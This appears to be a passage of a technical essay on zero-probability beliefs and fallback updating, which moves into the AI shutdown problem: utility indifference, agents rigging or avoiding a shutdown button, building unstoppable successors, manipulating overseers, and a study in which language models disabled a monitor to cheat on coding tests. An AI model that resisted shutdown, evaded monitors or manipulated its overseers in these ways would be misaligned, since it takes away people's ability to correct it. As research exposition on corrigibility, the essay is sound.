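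Kolmogorov concluded that conditioning on an isolated hypothesis of probability zero was inadmissible. According to *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), Émile Borel had asked for a more practical approach, specifying the measurement realistically enough that its possible results have positive probabilities. Bungert and Wacker (2020) note in *The lion in the attic* that without such care, almost any probability distribution can serve as the conditional one. *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) likewise holds that probability theory needs an extra criterion to single out an answer.

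The robot's designers could follow Borel and treat their zeros as limits of small numbers. (The numbers here and below are invented again, and the arithmetic on them comes from no source.) Let ε be the prior of D, and let δ be the chance that a camera fault shows an intact robot outside a deadly room. If a harmless room produces the sight half the time,

P(D | sight) = 0.5ε / (0.5ε + (1 − ε)δ).

As ε and δ both shrink to zero, the limit of the posterior depends on how they shrink. If they stay equal, the posterior tends to 1/3. If δ shrinks as ε², it tends to 1, and if ε shrinks as δ², it tends to 0. The designers therefore have to specify how small ε and δ are relative to each other, because setting both to zero loses that information.

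### Writing down the conditional probabilities directly

Another repair stops defining conditional probability as a ratio. Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti took P(A | B) as the basic notion, so that designers can write it down even for a B that has probability zero. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, sets out the rules. Given B, the probabilities must add up in the usual way, and B itself must have probability 1. If V is part of X and X is part of U, then

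P(V | U) = P(V | X) × P(X | U).

When P(X) is positive, this is the usual formula for conditional probability with both sides multiplied by P(X). When P(X) is zero, it becomes 0 = P(V | X) × 0, which is true for any value of P(V | X). The designers can therefore set P(D | an intact robot comes out) to any value from 0 to 1, and the robot will adopt that value if it sees this happen.

However, entries filled in one at a time can contradict each other. Halpern gives an example with four worlds in which the agent can condition only on certain pairs. The agent considers world 3 twice as likely as world 1, worlds 1 and 2 equally likely, world 2 twice as likely as world 4, and worlds 4 and 3 equally likely. No single entry breaks a rule, but together they imply that world 3 is four times as likely as itself. Popper functions exclude this by requiring that if the agent can condition on an event,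 it can also condition on any wider event that contains it. The agent then needs probabilities for all four worlds together, and none can satisfy the rules and match these entries.

Alfréd Rényi's conditional probability spaces also allow measures with an infinite total. For example, a robot might know that one of infinitely many numbered doors is dangerous and consider each equally likely to be the dangerous one. No ordinary probability distribution can represent this, because equal positive probabilities would add up to more than 1. In Rényi's system, the robot can count doors instead, and if it learns that the dangerous door is one of four, it gives each of those four a probability of 1/4.

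These systems allow a fallback belief but don't specify what it should be. They also need an entry for every null event the robot could observe. A camera can produce more images than anyone could list, so designers need a compact way to generate the entries.

### Ranked lists of beliefs

Economists have studied this problem because it arises in game theory, where a player who is certain that an opponent will never make some move still needs a belief to act on if the opponent makes it. *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) replaces the agent's single probability distribution with a ranked list of distributions. The agent conditions on an event by discarding every distribution that gives the event probability zero and conditioning the others in the usual way. It chooses between actions by comparing their expected values under the top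 distribution, and moves down the list only to break an exact tie.

They illustrate this with a die. The top distribution gives each of the six faces a probability of 1/6, the next gives each of the 12 edges 1/12, and the last gives each of the eight corners 1/8. A bettor with these beliefs prefers a bet that pays $1.01 on one face to a bet that pays $1 on a different face or any edge, because edges only count in a tie. If both bets pay $1, they tie on the faces, and she takes the one that includes the edges. If she learns that the die has not landed on a face, she drops the top distribution and bets on edges.

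Halpern describes an agent with a sequence of hypotheses about how the world works. When the agent observes something that had probability zero under the current hypothesis, it moves to the next one. A designer can put the planted belief first in the sequence and the fallback belief after it.

Infinitesimals are another way to write the same list. An infinitesimal is a positive number smaller than every positive real number. If ι is an infinitesimal, a list of two distributions p1 and p2 becomes roughly p1 + ι × p2. D then has an infinitesimal prior instead of a zero prior. The denominator is never zero for anything on the list, so the ordinary formula works.

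Halpern shows that with finitely many possible worlds, ranked lists and infinitesimals can represent exactly the same preferences between actions. With infinitely many worlds, infinitesimals can represent more. If there are finitely many worlds, Popper functions also correspond to ranked lists in which each distribution gives probability zero to the worlds covered by later ones. But a list with overlapping distributions can express views that a Popper function cannot, such as that two outcomes are equally likely except that one wins every tie. Designers working with a small set of worlds can choose between these systems mostly on convenience.

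### A fallback that admits D

Suppose the designers give the robot a list with two levels. The fallback level contains the earlier hypothesis "D and staged exits", in which the room is deadly and somebody sends out replacements.

| Level | Hypothesis | Probability within the level | Chance of seeing an intact robot today | The two multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Planted belief | 1 | 0 | 0 |
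| Fallback | D | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Fallback | Staged exits | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

While the top level is in force, the robot gives D probability zero. When it sees an intact robot, it discards the top level and conditions the fallback:

P(D | sight) = 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.15) ≈ 0.79.

A single observation has raised P(D) from 0 to 0.79. The agent never returns to the planted belief, and a second sighting raises P(D) to about 0.86. A robot due for scrapping would now enter at once, while one with a lot of future work to lose would wait for more evidence.

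An ordinary prior could have produced the same result. If the designers had given D a probability of seven in ten million and staging three in ten million, seeing an intact robot would have ruled out the planted belief and left D at 0.79. The zero matters only for evidence that the planted belief can explain.

Second-hand reports can be mistaken, so they are evidence of that kind and leave the robot's working probability for D at zero. But the conditioning rule updates every level that gives a report positive probability, including the fallback that the robot isn't using yet. Suppose reports read "intact" with probability 0.8 under D and 0.5 under staging, and eight of the first ten do. Within the fallback, the odds on D rise from 7 to 3 to about 16 to 1. If the robot then sees an intact robot for itself, P(D) jumps from 0 to 0.96, instead of the 0.79 it would have reached without the reports.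 Designers who monitored only the top level would have had no warning of the larger jump.

The fallback can also affect what the robot does before anything contradicts the planted belief. Blume and colleagues designed their system so that an agent never picks an action that is worse than an alternative in some possible states and better in none. Suppose the robot could look through a window into the room without using any time or power. Under the top level, the robot is already certain of what it would see, so looking and not looking are exactly tied. With a plain zero, the robot would be indifferent, but the fallback breaks the tie in favour of looking because the robot would benefit from learning that the room is harmless. Looking usually takes a little time or power, though, and even the smallest amount is enough to stop the robot from looking.

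### A fallback that denies D again

The designers could also leave D out of the fallback. Suppose they give probability 0.9 to staged exits and 0.1 to the local accident, in which some quirk of this doorway puts most of the destroyed robots back together. Under the accident, the chance of seeing an intact robot is 0.8. After the sighting, the robot assigns probability 0.45 / 0.53, or about 0.85, to staging and 0.15 to the accident. D still has probability zero, and no number of further sightings will raise it.

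The two robots started with the same planted belief, the same zero and the same certainty, and they saw the same thing. One now thinks the room is probably harmless, while the other is sure it is deadly. A rule for null events specifies in advance what a robot will believe once something contradicts its planted belief, so whether the robot can learn the truth depends on this fallback. The original zero only determines which observations trigger the fallback.

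This changes what an attacker who wants the robot in the room has to do. Ten forged reports can be enough to overcome a small prior. With the list that admits D, even a thousand forged reports have no direct effect, but one convincing fake of an event that the top level rules out is enough. Rolling an undamaged robot out from behind the door might work. The designers can block this by including a tiny chance of a camera fault in the top level, say one in a billion, so that no sighting has probability zero. The robot then attributes each such sighting to a camera fault and keeps the planted belief, because the belief's only rivals are on a lower level.

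The designers could also use the gap deliberately. They could choose a signal to which the top level gives probability zero, such as a signed message from the control room, and have the fallback give D probability 1. The message would then release the robot from the planted belief, but anyone who managed to copy it could do the same.

A fallback that denies D still gives other events probability zero. If staging and the accident both imply that this robot would not survive in the room, and a motor fault carries it in, the fallback will also have given its survival probability zero. The designers could add a third level, but it would have the same problem. Halpern's definition leaves conditioning undefined for any event to which every level gives probability zero, so the update would again be 0 / 0.

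The designers could end the regress with a last hypothesis that gives some probability to every possible observation, so that none can contradict it. One such hypothesis is that the sensors are producing random noise. But a robot that came to believe its sensors were producing noise would ignore its camera everywhere, including in corridors with people in them. Limiting the hypothesis to images of this door would be safer, provided the designers can specify which images those are.

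### Choosing a new prior after a surprise

Ortoleva (2012), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, proposes a rule that doesn't need a ranked list. The agent has several candidate priors and a probability for each, which he calls a prior over priors. It acts only on the most probable candidate. When news arrives, the agent checks the probability of that news under this candidate. If the probability is above a threshold, the agent conditions the candidate on the news as usual. Otherwise it updates the probabilities of all the candidates by Bayes' rule, selects the one that is now most probable, and conditions that one on the news.

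With the threshold at zero, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian except after null events. Suppose the robot gives 0.9 to the planted belief, 0.07 to a harmless room and 0.03 to staging. When it sees an intact robot, these weights become proportional to 0, 0.056 and 0.015. The robot switches to the harmless room, and P(D) goes from 0 to 1. The ranked list gave 0.79 from the same ratio of D to staging because it averaged the remaining hypotheses instead of adopting the most probable one. If the designers swap the two small numbers, staging has the larger weight, 0.035 to 0.024, and P(D) stays at zero. A small misjudgement about the candidates can therefore change whether P(D) ends up at 0 or 1.

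If candidates tied for first place, the rule would not determine which one to choose. Ortoleva therefore requires a unique winner, and explains that without this condition the model would have no predictive power, because it would fit any agent that maximises expected utility at each point, however the agent formed its beliefs.

He also derives the rule from a condition that designers could apply to any set of fallbacks. If the agent is sure of A2 after learning A1, sure of A3 after learning A2, and sure of A1 after learning A3, then its preferences must be the same after learning any of the three. Otherwise the agent would behave differently depending on which one it learned, even though learning each makes it sure of the next.

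If the threshold is above zero, the agent also changes its prior after news that was improbable but not impossible. Ortoleva was interested in investors and others who overreact to shocks, but a threshold above zero also gives anyone trying to persuade the robot a new way to do it. Suppose the threshold is 0.01 and the robot tests each delivery of news separately. Under the planted belief, an "intact" report has a chance of 0.2, so reports that arrive one at a time never trigger a change. Three reports in the same delivery have a joint chance of 0.008, which is below the threshold. The robot then compares its candidates, using the probabilities from the previous example, and the harmless room wins easily.

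Testing the robot's whole record each time would remove this loophole. But even 21 consecutive reports supporting the planted belief have a joint probability under 0.01, so the robot would soon reconsider its prior after every report.

An agent that switches models in this way departs from Bayes' rule, which exposes it to sets of bets that guarantee it a loss (Dutch books). Weinstein (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, shows that these losses are small if the switches are rare. An agent that switches only after events it had given probability zero doesn't depart from Bayes' rule, since the rule doesn't cover such events.

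### Whether a zero can ever be reasonable

Philosophers call the requirement behind Cromwell's rule "regularity". Hájek, in *Staying Regular?*, gives its general form as "if X is possible, then the probability of X is positive". Versions differ on what counts as possible. In the version Easwaran discusses, a proposition is possible for an agent if the agent isn't certain it is false.

David Lewis and Brian Skyrms both defended regularity in 1980. Lewis wanted an agent to be able to condition on anything that is true in some possible world, and the formula fails when that proposition has probability zero. He also objected that an agent that gives some propositions probability zero would stubbornly refuse to believe them "no matter what the evidence in their favor". Skyrms argued that an agent that gives D probability zero should consider it fair to give away a ticket that pays $1 if D is true,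 even though it can lose on that deal and can't gain.

Easwaran answers each of these objections. An agent can condition on a proposition of probability zero if conditional probability isn't defined as a ratio, as in Popper's system. On stubbornness, he points out that learning one proposition of probability zero can raise the probability of another to any value, as when the robot's P(D) went from 0 to 0.79. He thinks that if the agent could never learn such a proposition, refusing to believe it on other evidence would not be stubborn. The free ticket has an expected value of zero, so keeping it and giving it away are tied, and he argues that an agent can settle such ties by looking at what is possible. The robot can refuse to give the ticket away because it might lose by doing so and could not gain.

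This last answer requires a distinction between "probability zero" and "certainly false". Timothy Williamson took probability 1 to be the highest possible degree of belief, and therefore presumably absolute certainty, which would rule out that distinction. Easwaran replies that a full description of an agent's belief includes not only this number but also the agent's conditional probabilities and the set of possibilities it leaves open. Hájek also argues that conditional probability is at least as basic as unconditional probability.

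The best case against regularity comes from examples involving infinity. A fair coin could land heads on every toss of an endless series. The probability of this is at most 1/2^n for every n, so no positive real number is small enough. Lewis and Skyrms proposed infinitesimals for such cases, but Williamson argued in 2007 that these don't help. Since the first toss is fair, the chance of heads on every toss from the first onwards must be half the chance of heads on every toss from the second onwards. But both are endless runs of fair tosses, so they should be equally probable, and only zero equals half of itself. Easwaran adds that an infinitesimal prior is still hard to raise, because the proposition can become probable only through evidence that also had an infinitesimal probability.

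The dispute continues. Thong's *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity* (2023) gives a counterexample to the methods that de Finetti, Hájek and Easwaran suggested for ranking possible events of probability zero above impossible ones.

None of the infinite examples gives designers a good reason to assign D probability zero. They involve one exact outcome among infinitely many similar ones, whereas "the room is harmless" is one of a handful of possibilities that anybody could check by sending in a robot. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, remarks that endless coin tosses don't come up in scientific practice and argues that ordinary probabilities can be regular enough for the cases that do.

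Practical limits are a better excuse for zero priors. Greco (2025) objects in *Humility and Complexity* that only ideally rational agents that know every logical truth could satisfy regularity. A robot with limited memory will leave out hypotheses that nobody thought of, and it may lose others to rounding or resampling. Its designers can't avoid every zero, so they should set a fallback belief even if they never plant a false belief.

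Deliberately assigning D probability zero can be reasonable in Easwaran's sense if the right observation would lead the robot to believe D. That requires a fallback that allows for D, so the robot could still learn the truth. To prevent this, the designers have to rule out D at every level, and then Lewis's complaint about stubbornness fully applies.

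## Checking how an agent with a fixed false belief bets and plans around a shutdown button

The agent uses a fallback belief only after something has contradicted the planted one. Until then, it plans and bets as if the planted belief were certain, and it can do damage even if nothing ever contradicts that belief. Researchers have worked this out in most detail for a shutdown button, where the planted belief would be "the button will stay up" and D would be "the button will go down".

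### Making an agent indifferent to the button

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked how to build a corrigible agent, one that lets its programmers correct it or switch it off. In their model, the agent takes a first action, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent sees which and takes a second action. The programmers have one utility function, U_N, that rewards ordinary work, and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. They want the button because U_N may contain mistakes.

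The obvious design scores the agent by U_N if the button stays up and by U_S if it goes down. Soares and colleagues prove that this can fail in two ways. If shutdown scores too low, the agent will work to keep the button up, for example by deceiving the programmers. If it scores too high, the agent will work to get the button pressed, and might do harm on purpose to frighten the programmers into pressing it. Balancing the two scores in advance wouldn't last, because an agent that started out indifferent could win a lottery and then have a good reason to keep running.

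They therefore used a technique of Stuart Armstrong's, who was one of the authors, to recalculate the balance for every first action a. If the button goes down, the agent gets U_S plus a correcting term:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

Here E[X | Y; a] is the expected value of X, given Y, after action a. The first half of f pays the agent what it would have expected to earn if the button had stayed up. The second half takes away what it expects to earn by shutting down. In the press case, the expected total is therefore

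E[U_S | press; a] + f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a].

The agent expects exactly the same utility whether or not the button is pressed, so the value of a first action a is E[U_N | no press; a], however likely a press is.

The agent does shut down when the button is pressed, because f depends only on the first action and can't influence the choice of the second. It also won't give up any U_N just to change the chance of a press. But it chooses its first action exactly as a U_N-maximiser would if it gave a press probability zero. It acts as if the button will stay up, though its real beliefs can be accurate. Its choices would be the same if it really believed this, so the theorem can be used to test what a planted certainty does to an agent's plans.

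### The coin and the arm

Soares and colleagues use a coin toss to illustrate the problem. Heads is worth 10 to the agent and tails is worth nothing. The agent can either watch the toss or build a tiny arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

If the agent watches, it learns nothing about the coin from an unpressed button, and the toss has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays up only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value is 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, and would do so even if building it reduced the payoff by any amount less than 5.

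The arm doesn't affect the coin. The coin lands tails half the time, and when it does, the arm presses the button and the agent shuts down. The plan looks good to an agent with accurate beliefs because the correcting term gives it 10 whenever the button is pressed. It looks good to an agent with a planted zero because of how designers can create that zero, which is by deleting every history that contains a press and scaling up the rest. With the arm in place, every history with tails contains a press, so the deletion also removes tails and leaves the agent certain of heads.

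David Lewis called this sort of behaviour "an irrational policy of managing the news" in 1981, when he criticised evidential decision theory for recommending it. That theory rates an action by how good it would be to learn that you had taken it. The agent ties the bad news to an event it has ruled out, then acts as if the bad news were impossible too.

The agent with the arm values the toss at 10 whatever the odds on the coin. Even if heads had a chance of one in a million, it would turn down a certain 9 for the toss. An agent that can't reach its own button could commit itself to doing something destructive after every disappointing result, so that the programmers press the button. It is just as bad if an arm already exists that presses the button on heads, because the agent then expects 0 and would give up as much as 5 to have the arm removed. Programmers who tend to shut the agent down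 after what it considers very good news have the same effect as this arm, so the agent has a reason to change them.

The robot outside the restricted room could do something similar. Suppose its designers deleted every history in which the room is ever harmless, and the robot can hire a technician who would reliably make a deadly room safe. If the robot arranges for the technician to do this only if tomorrow's delivery is late, it will be certain that the delivery will be on time, because every history with a late delivery would include a harmless room. The designers can avoid this by ruling out only possibilities that are settled before the robot acts, such as the room being harmless this morning.

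### Successors without a button

Soares and colleagues also wanted the agent to make sure that any machine it builds obeys the button, but their design gives it no reason to do so. Suppose the agent is writing control software for heavy machinery on a building site, and software that ignores the button would be slightly quicker to write. The agent will write the software that ignores the button, however little time that saves and however low the utility U_S assigns to machinery that can't be stopped.

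The planted belief explains this, since an agent that is sure nobody will press the button won't spend any time on what happens if somebody does. The correcting term leads to the same result. If the quicker version gains 0.001 by U_N and loses a million by U_S, the term cancels the loss of a million and adds the 0.001. According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's own version of the technique avoids this failure but still makes agents act as if they had incorrect beliefs, and so take bad gambles.

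Telling the agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour above everything else may not work, because it might then spend huge resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Someone therefore has to decide how much ordinary work the agent should give up to keep the button working. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks the agent's goals instead of setting a single rate for trading one against another, and proves that the resulting agent is corrigible over a single step.

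The successor problem also arises with the room. A robot whose prior rules out only its own survival there can still believe that the room is harmless to everyone else. It has no reason to make the robots it builds believe that they wouldn't survive, and it might build one specifically to send in.

### A small probability held fixed

A designer might blame all this on the zero and switch to a small probability. This doesn't help if the agent holds the small probability fixed whatever it does. (The arithmetic on small probabilities and on bets comes from no source.)

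Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.01 to a button press under every plan. With the arm in place, the button is pressed exactly when the coin lands tails, so the agent must assign 0.01 to tails and 0.99 to heads. The toss is then worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, only 0.1 less than 10.

| Agent's probability of a press | Value of watching the coin | Value of building the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 5 | 10 |
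| Fixed at one in a million | 5 | 9.99999 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 5 | 9.9 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fixed at 0.99 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Depends on the arm | 5 | 5 |

An agent in the 0.99 row has the opposite delusion. It would prefer an arm that presses the button on heads, and it values that arm at 9.9. The agent with a fixed belief of 0.5 gets the right answer only because its belief happens to match the coin's true probability.

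In the last row, the agent knows what the arm is for. It may have started with a 1% chance that the programmers will press the button, but it works out that building the arm raises that chance to about a half. It still treats the coin as fair, so it expects to gain nothing from the arm, and if building the arm has any downside, watching is the better choice.

The fault is therefore in holding a belief fixed when the causal facts contradict it. A prior of zero always has this fault when the agent could cause the event it rules out, because no plan can raise the probability. A small prior has it only if designers clamp the probability, for example by resetting it to 0.01 each time the agent compares plans. If they assign the 1% to the programmers' decision and let the agent calculate the rest from how the button works, it will predict the arm's effects correctly. They would also have to let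 the 1% depend on how the agent behaves. Otherwise, the agent could still manage the news by threatening to do something that would make any programmer press the button.

### Bets on the button

A false certainty can make an agent lose a lot of money on bets, even if the agent can't build anything. Suppose the true chance of a button press is 1%, the agent values money in proportion to the amount, and someone offers to buy from it a ticket that pays $1 million if the button is pressed. A fair price would be $10,000.

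An agent that assigns probability zero to having to pay would sell the ticket for one cent. An agent that assigns one in a million would want a little over $1. If it sells at $2, it loses an average of $9,998, which is almost as bad as the first agent's loss. But it would never promise more than $10,000 in exchange for one cent, while the agent at zero would promise any amount.

The two agents also react differently to a warning. Suppose a programmer reaches for the button, which is a million times more likely if a press is coming than if it isn't. The agent with a prior of one in a million moves to about even odds and now wants $500,000 for the ticket. The agent with a prior of zero still sells it for one cent, quite possibly to that programmer.

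A supply contract with a heavy penalty if the agent stops work can serve as a bet on whether it will be shut down. An agent that is certain it will never stop would sign the contract for a trivial discount. An agent with accurate beliefs and the correcting term would also sign, because the term compensates it for whatever it loses if the button is pressed.

### Intervening instead of conditioning

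Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning, usually done with Judea Pearl's do-operator, might stop an agent managing the news. Conditioning on "the button stayed up" gives the agent evidence about whatever might have pushed it. Under the intervention do(button up), the agent instead supposes that something outside the model holds the button up, whatever pushes on it. An agent that plans this way imagines the coin landing tails, the arm pushing and the button not moving. The coin is still fair, so the arm is worth 5, the same as watching.

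John Wentworth and David Lorell built a design on this in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a LessWrong forum post. Their agent contains two subagents, and if either vetoes an action, the agent takes a default action instead. One subagent cares about ordinary work and plans under do(button up), while the other cares about shutting down and plans under do(button down). Each is certain it is right about the button, so they agree to give full control to whichever turns out to be right. Until then, the shutdown subagent should veto any successor that would ignore the button. Neither subagent sees any way to influence the button, so neither should try, though Wentworth and Lorell were least sure of this claim.

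A commenter thought he had found a plan to rig the button that both subagents would approve. He imagined three equally likely cases. In the first the button goes down, in the second it stays up, and both subagents value each of these cases at 0. In the third the AI wins control of the button, which is worth 6 to the work subagent and −6 to the shutdown subagent. If the AI would press the button in the third case, conditioning gives the work subagent an expected value of 0 and the shutdown subagent −3. If it would leave the button up, those values are 3 and 0, so both prefer this plan. The reply was that he had used conditioning where the proposal uses the do operator. With do, each subagent averages over all three cases whatever the AI does with the button, so they expect 2 and −2 under either plan.

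The commenter accepted this but pointed out that the subagents also have no reason to let people near the button. Both expect it to move or stay still without any ordinary cause, and both have bet everything on reading it correctly, so they might want to keep it in a vault full of sensors where nobody can cut the wires. Wentworth and Lorell had already said that their agent would not try to keep the button working or the operators alive.

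Jessica Taylor objected that an outsider with normal beliefs can make money by betting against the agent, because the agent acts as if the button's position had nothing to do with whether a person pushes it. She had found this behavior when she studied a similar design in *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*.

For example, suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody will push the button, and the button goes down if and only if somebody pushes it. A ticket that pays $1 if the button stays up after a push or goes down without one is therefore worthless. The work subagent expects the button to stay up even if somebody pushes it, so it values the ticket at 1 cent. The shutdown subagent expects the button to go down even if nobody pushes it, so it values the ticket at 99 cents. If both have a use for money, they would agree to buy a million of these tickets at half a cent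 each, and the agent would lose $5,000.

An agent that conditions on no press concludes that nobody will push the button, so it wouldn't buy the tickets and would sell the $1 million one for a cent. Conditioning therefore distorts the agent's beliefs about people and coins. Intervention leaves those beliefs accurate, but it cuts the link between the push and the button, which conditioning keeps.

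Taylor didn't think the losing bets ruled the proposal out, since she expected corrigible agents to be inefficient in some ways. The reply to her was to try adding another subagent that uses the undistorted model of the world and cares only about making money in the agent's internal betting. Its trades would pull the agent's probabilities back to sensible values. The reply included no good argument either way on whether this subagent would give the agent a reason to influence the button. It seems likely that it would if the subagent ever holds a large stake in the outcome and has any say in what the agent does.

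Taylor's post also describes a more dangerous problem, which she credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky. If people push the button and it fails to go down, they will try to stop the AI some other way, perhaps with bombs. An agent that plans for a button magically held up takes this possibility seriously, so it has a reason to manipulate people beforehand to prevent it. Taylor attributes both problems to the agent ignoring most of the real probability, which leaves it with odd beliefs about how people's actions relate to the button.

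### Holtman's zero-probability conditionals

The correcting term can also fail in the opposite situation, when the agent correctly believes with certainty that a press is coming. The term contains E[U_N | no press; a], and the agent gives "no press" probability zero, so the term is undefined.

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, encountered this in a simulated car factory. The agent can build ten cars per step. A petrol car is worth 2 until the people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 afterwards, while an electric car is always worth 1. The people will press the button at the end of step six, but the agent can give up one car in a step to lobby for an earlier or later press. It predicts its world perfectly, so just before the press it is certain that the button will be pressed.

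Holtman had the simulator replace the undefined value with zero, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary. The agent then lobbied to delay the press. He notes that no other constant would have balanced the two sides either. (A fallback belief would supply a value that varies with the situation, but the designers would have to choose that belief.)

He then removed both conditions from the term, leaving E[U_N; a] − E[U_S; a]. This version worked much better, but an agent with strong lobbying power lobbied for an earlier press. The term's expectations start from the step before the press, so they count that step's cars again. If the agent built nine petrol cars while lobbying, those cars are worth 18 under U_N and −18 under U_S, so the term adds an unwanted bonus of 36. Because the agent discounts later rewards, it lobbies to get the bonus sooner.

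Holtman's own design calculates the correction when the button is pressed, as the value the agent could still get from that point under the old goal minus the value it could get under the new one. It doesn't condition on whether a press happens, so it avoids the problem of conditioning on an event with probability zero.

Holtman also simulated the button-pressing arm. The agent can build the arm without using resources and gamble one step's production. If it wins, it makes 20 cars instead of 10. If it loses, it makes none and the arm presses the button. An agent with the 2015 correcting term gambled at every chance of winning he tried, from 30% to 70%. An uncorrected agent gambled only at 70%, because it would lose future petrol cars if the button were pressed. Holtman's agent ignores the arm and considers only the odds, so it will gamble once its chance of winning reaches 50%, which still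 breaks the rule against causing a press. His remedy is a world where the agent can take the same gamble without the arm, and where building the arm uses up resources.

Holtman claims that his full design meets all of the 2015 requirements, including the one about successors. A commenter on the Wentworth–Lorell proposal presented Holtman's work as a solution, but Wentworth spent about an hour on the paper and concluded that it basically doesn't work. He argued that before the button is pressed, the agent acts as if it will pursue its old goal forever, so it prefers successors that won't stop. The commenter replied that only a simpler version of the agent lacks a preference for stoppable successors, and that Holtman's simulations show the full version choosing them.

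In the test case they settled on, the agent chooses once between a machine that builds a petrol car every step forever and a machine that switches to electric cars after the button is pressed. Wentworth predicted that the simpler agent would actively prefer the machine that doesn't respond to the button, but was less confident about the full version.

A rough calculation supports him for the simpler agent. After the press, the correction gives the agent whatever reward the old goal would yield from that point. Over ten remaining steps, before discounting, the unstoppable machine scores 20 under the old goal and the switching machine scores 10. This calculation leaves out a second correction in the full version, and the exchange ended without a result for that version.

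### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Newer proposals also ask the agent to ignore its influence on shutdown, and critics have found similar side effects. Elliott Thornley proposed agents with no preference between histories of different lengths, so that they won't give anything up to postpone a shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares agents trained on this idea to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he would rather have kept his money. The dodger overlooks that paying his taxes makes jail less likely.

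In Thorstad's example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. The trained agent chooses each length equally often, regardless of how many coins it could collect in the longer game. Thorstad considers this a large sacrifice for safety. Some of that sacrifice is deliberate, because an agent that preferred the longer game would have a reason to resist shutdown.

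Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, makes a different objection to Thornley's approach: the agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed. When it plans for a long history, it assumes it will last that long, however unlikely that is. The coin agent makes the same kind of mistake when it assumes the button won't be pressed.

Hudson's own method gives the agent a free way to refuse a shutdown or a change of goal. It then rewards each action with the value the agent predicts for that action if the agent refuses, plus a small bonus for accepting. The agent has no reason to give anything up to block the button, since it can refuse for free, and the bonus leads it to accept. In the coin example, this removes the agent's reason to prefer the arm. If the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, an agent that refused to shut down would still have lost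 the toss, so the arm is worth 5, the same as watching.

Hudson also lets the agent refuse changes to the successors it builds, and adds a large penalty for building any that aren't corrigible. This assumes the designers can list the actions that would create such machines, and Hudson leaves a full definition to later work.

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the goal in their instructions. The models were given coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When they knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time with the ordinary goal and 1% with the transformed one. They tried to cheat about as often with either goal, as Hudson intended, because the method changes only how an agent responds to shutdown.

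Hudson's agent still makes some bad bets, for the same reason as with the coin. It would charge a fair price for a ticket that pays out if the button is pressed, because refusing to shut down wouldn't prevent the press. But if a contract carries a penalty for shutting down, the agent evaluates it as if it would refuse to shut down, so it ignores the penalty and signs. If someone then presses the button, the agent shuts down and its owners have to pay the penalty.

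## Getting the behaviour from an agent with accurate beliefs

The correcting term for the shutdown button makes an agent act as if nobody will press it, even when the agent knows that somebody might. Stuart Armstrong generalised this idea into a method in which designers change which possible worlds matter to the agent without changing its probabilities. The robot outside the restricted room could then know that the room is harmless and still behave as if it were deadly.

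### Exchanging probability for utility

An agent weights the utility differences between its actions in each possible world by that world's probability, so designers can change its choices by adjusting either number. Armstrong's *Utility vs Probability* shows this for an event X that the agent can't affect. Doubling the utility differences in the worlds where X happens changes the agent's choices exactly as doubling its odds on X would.

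Suppose the robot is 99% sure, correctly, that the room is harmless, and its designers want it to act as if it were 99% sure that the room is deadly. The odds on a deadly room would have to rise from 1:99 to 99:1, so the designers multiply the utility in deadly-room worlds by 9,801. (The probabilities are invented, as before, and the calculation comes from no source.) New evidence still counts, because each report changes the robot's odds on a deadly room by the same factor as it would with a small planted prior. To imitate a prior of zero for D, the designers instead multiply the utility in harmless-room worlds by zero, so nothing the robot does in those worlds affects its score.

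A commenter on the post worked out that an agent with accurate beliefs can be made to imitate a believer by changing its utilities only if it gives some probability to every world the believer thinks possible. If the robot gives zero probability to the room being deadly, no change to its utilities will make it act as if the room were deadly.

### A miracle on a noisy wire

Armstrong wanted an AI to act as if some event were almost certain when its designers know that the event is almost impossible. The AI may be much cleverer than they are and know everything they know, so they can't rely on fooling it. His solution, which he called false thermodynamic miracles, has four steps:

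1. The designers set up a wire that runs through a noisy gas. A signal almost always gets through. Very rarely, the gas molecules happen to move in just the right way to wipe out the signal and write a random one in its place. This is the thermodynamic miracle, and Armstrong assumes that the AI can't cause it or make it more likely.
2. At the far end is a second AI, which turns on only if it receives a particular 100-digit binary code, called ON. If it receives anything else, it erases itself.
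3. The designers give the first AI a utility function that has the same constant value, C, in every world where no miracle happens at that point on the wire. In worlds with a miracle, its utility depends on events in the usual way.
4. The designers send ON.

The first AI knows that ON will almost certainly arrive. But its actions affect its utility only if there is a miracle, in which case the far end receives 100 random digits. The chance that these match the ON signal is 2^−100, or about one in 10^30, so the first AI plans as if the second AI were going to erase itself.

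Then ON arrives, as everybody expected. The first AI cares about only one remaining possibility, that a miracle replaced ON with identical code. So it now acts as if that had happened, and adapts to a world in which the second AI is running. The miracle is "false" because the designers know that the original signal went through.

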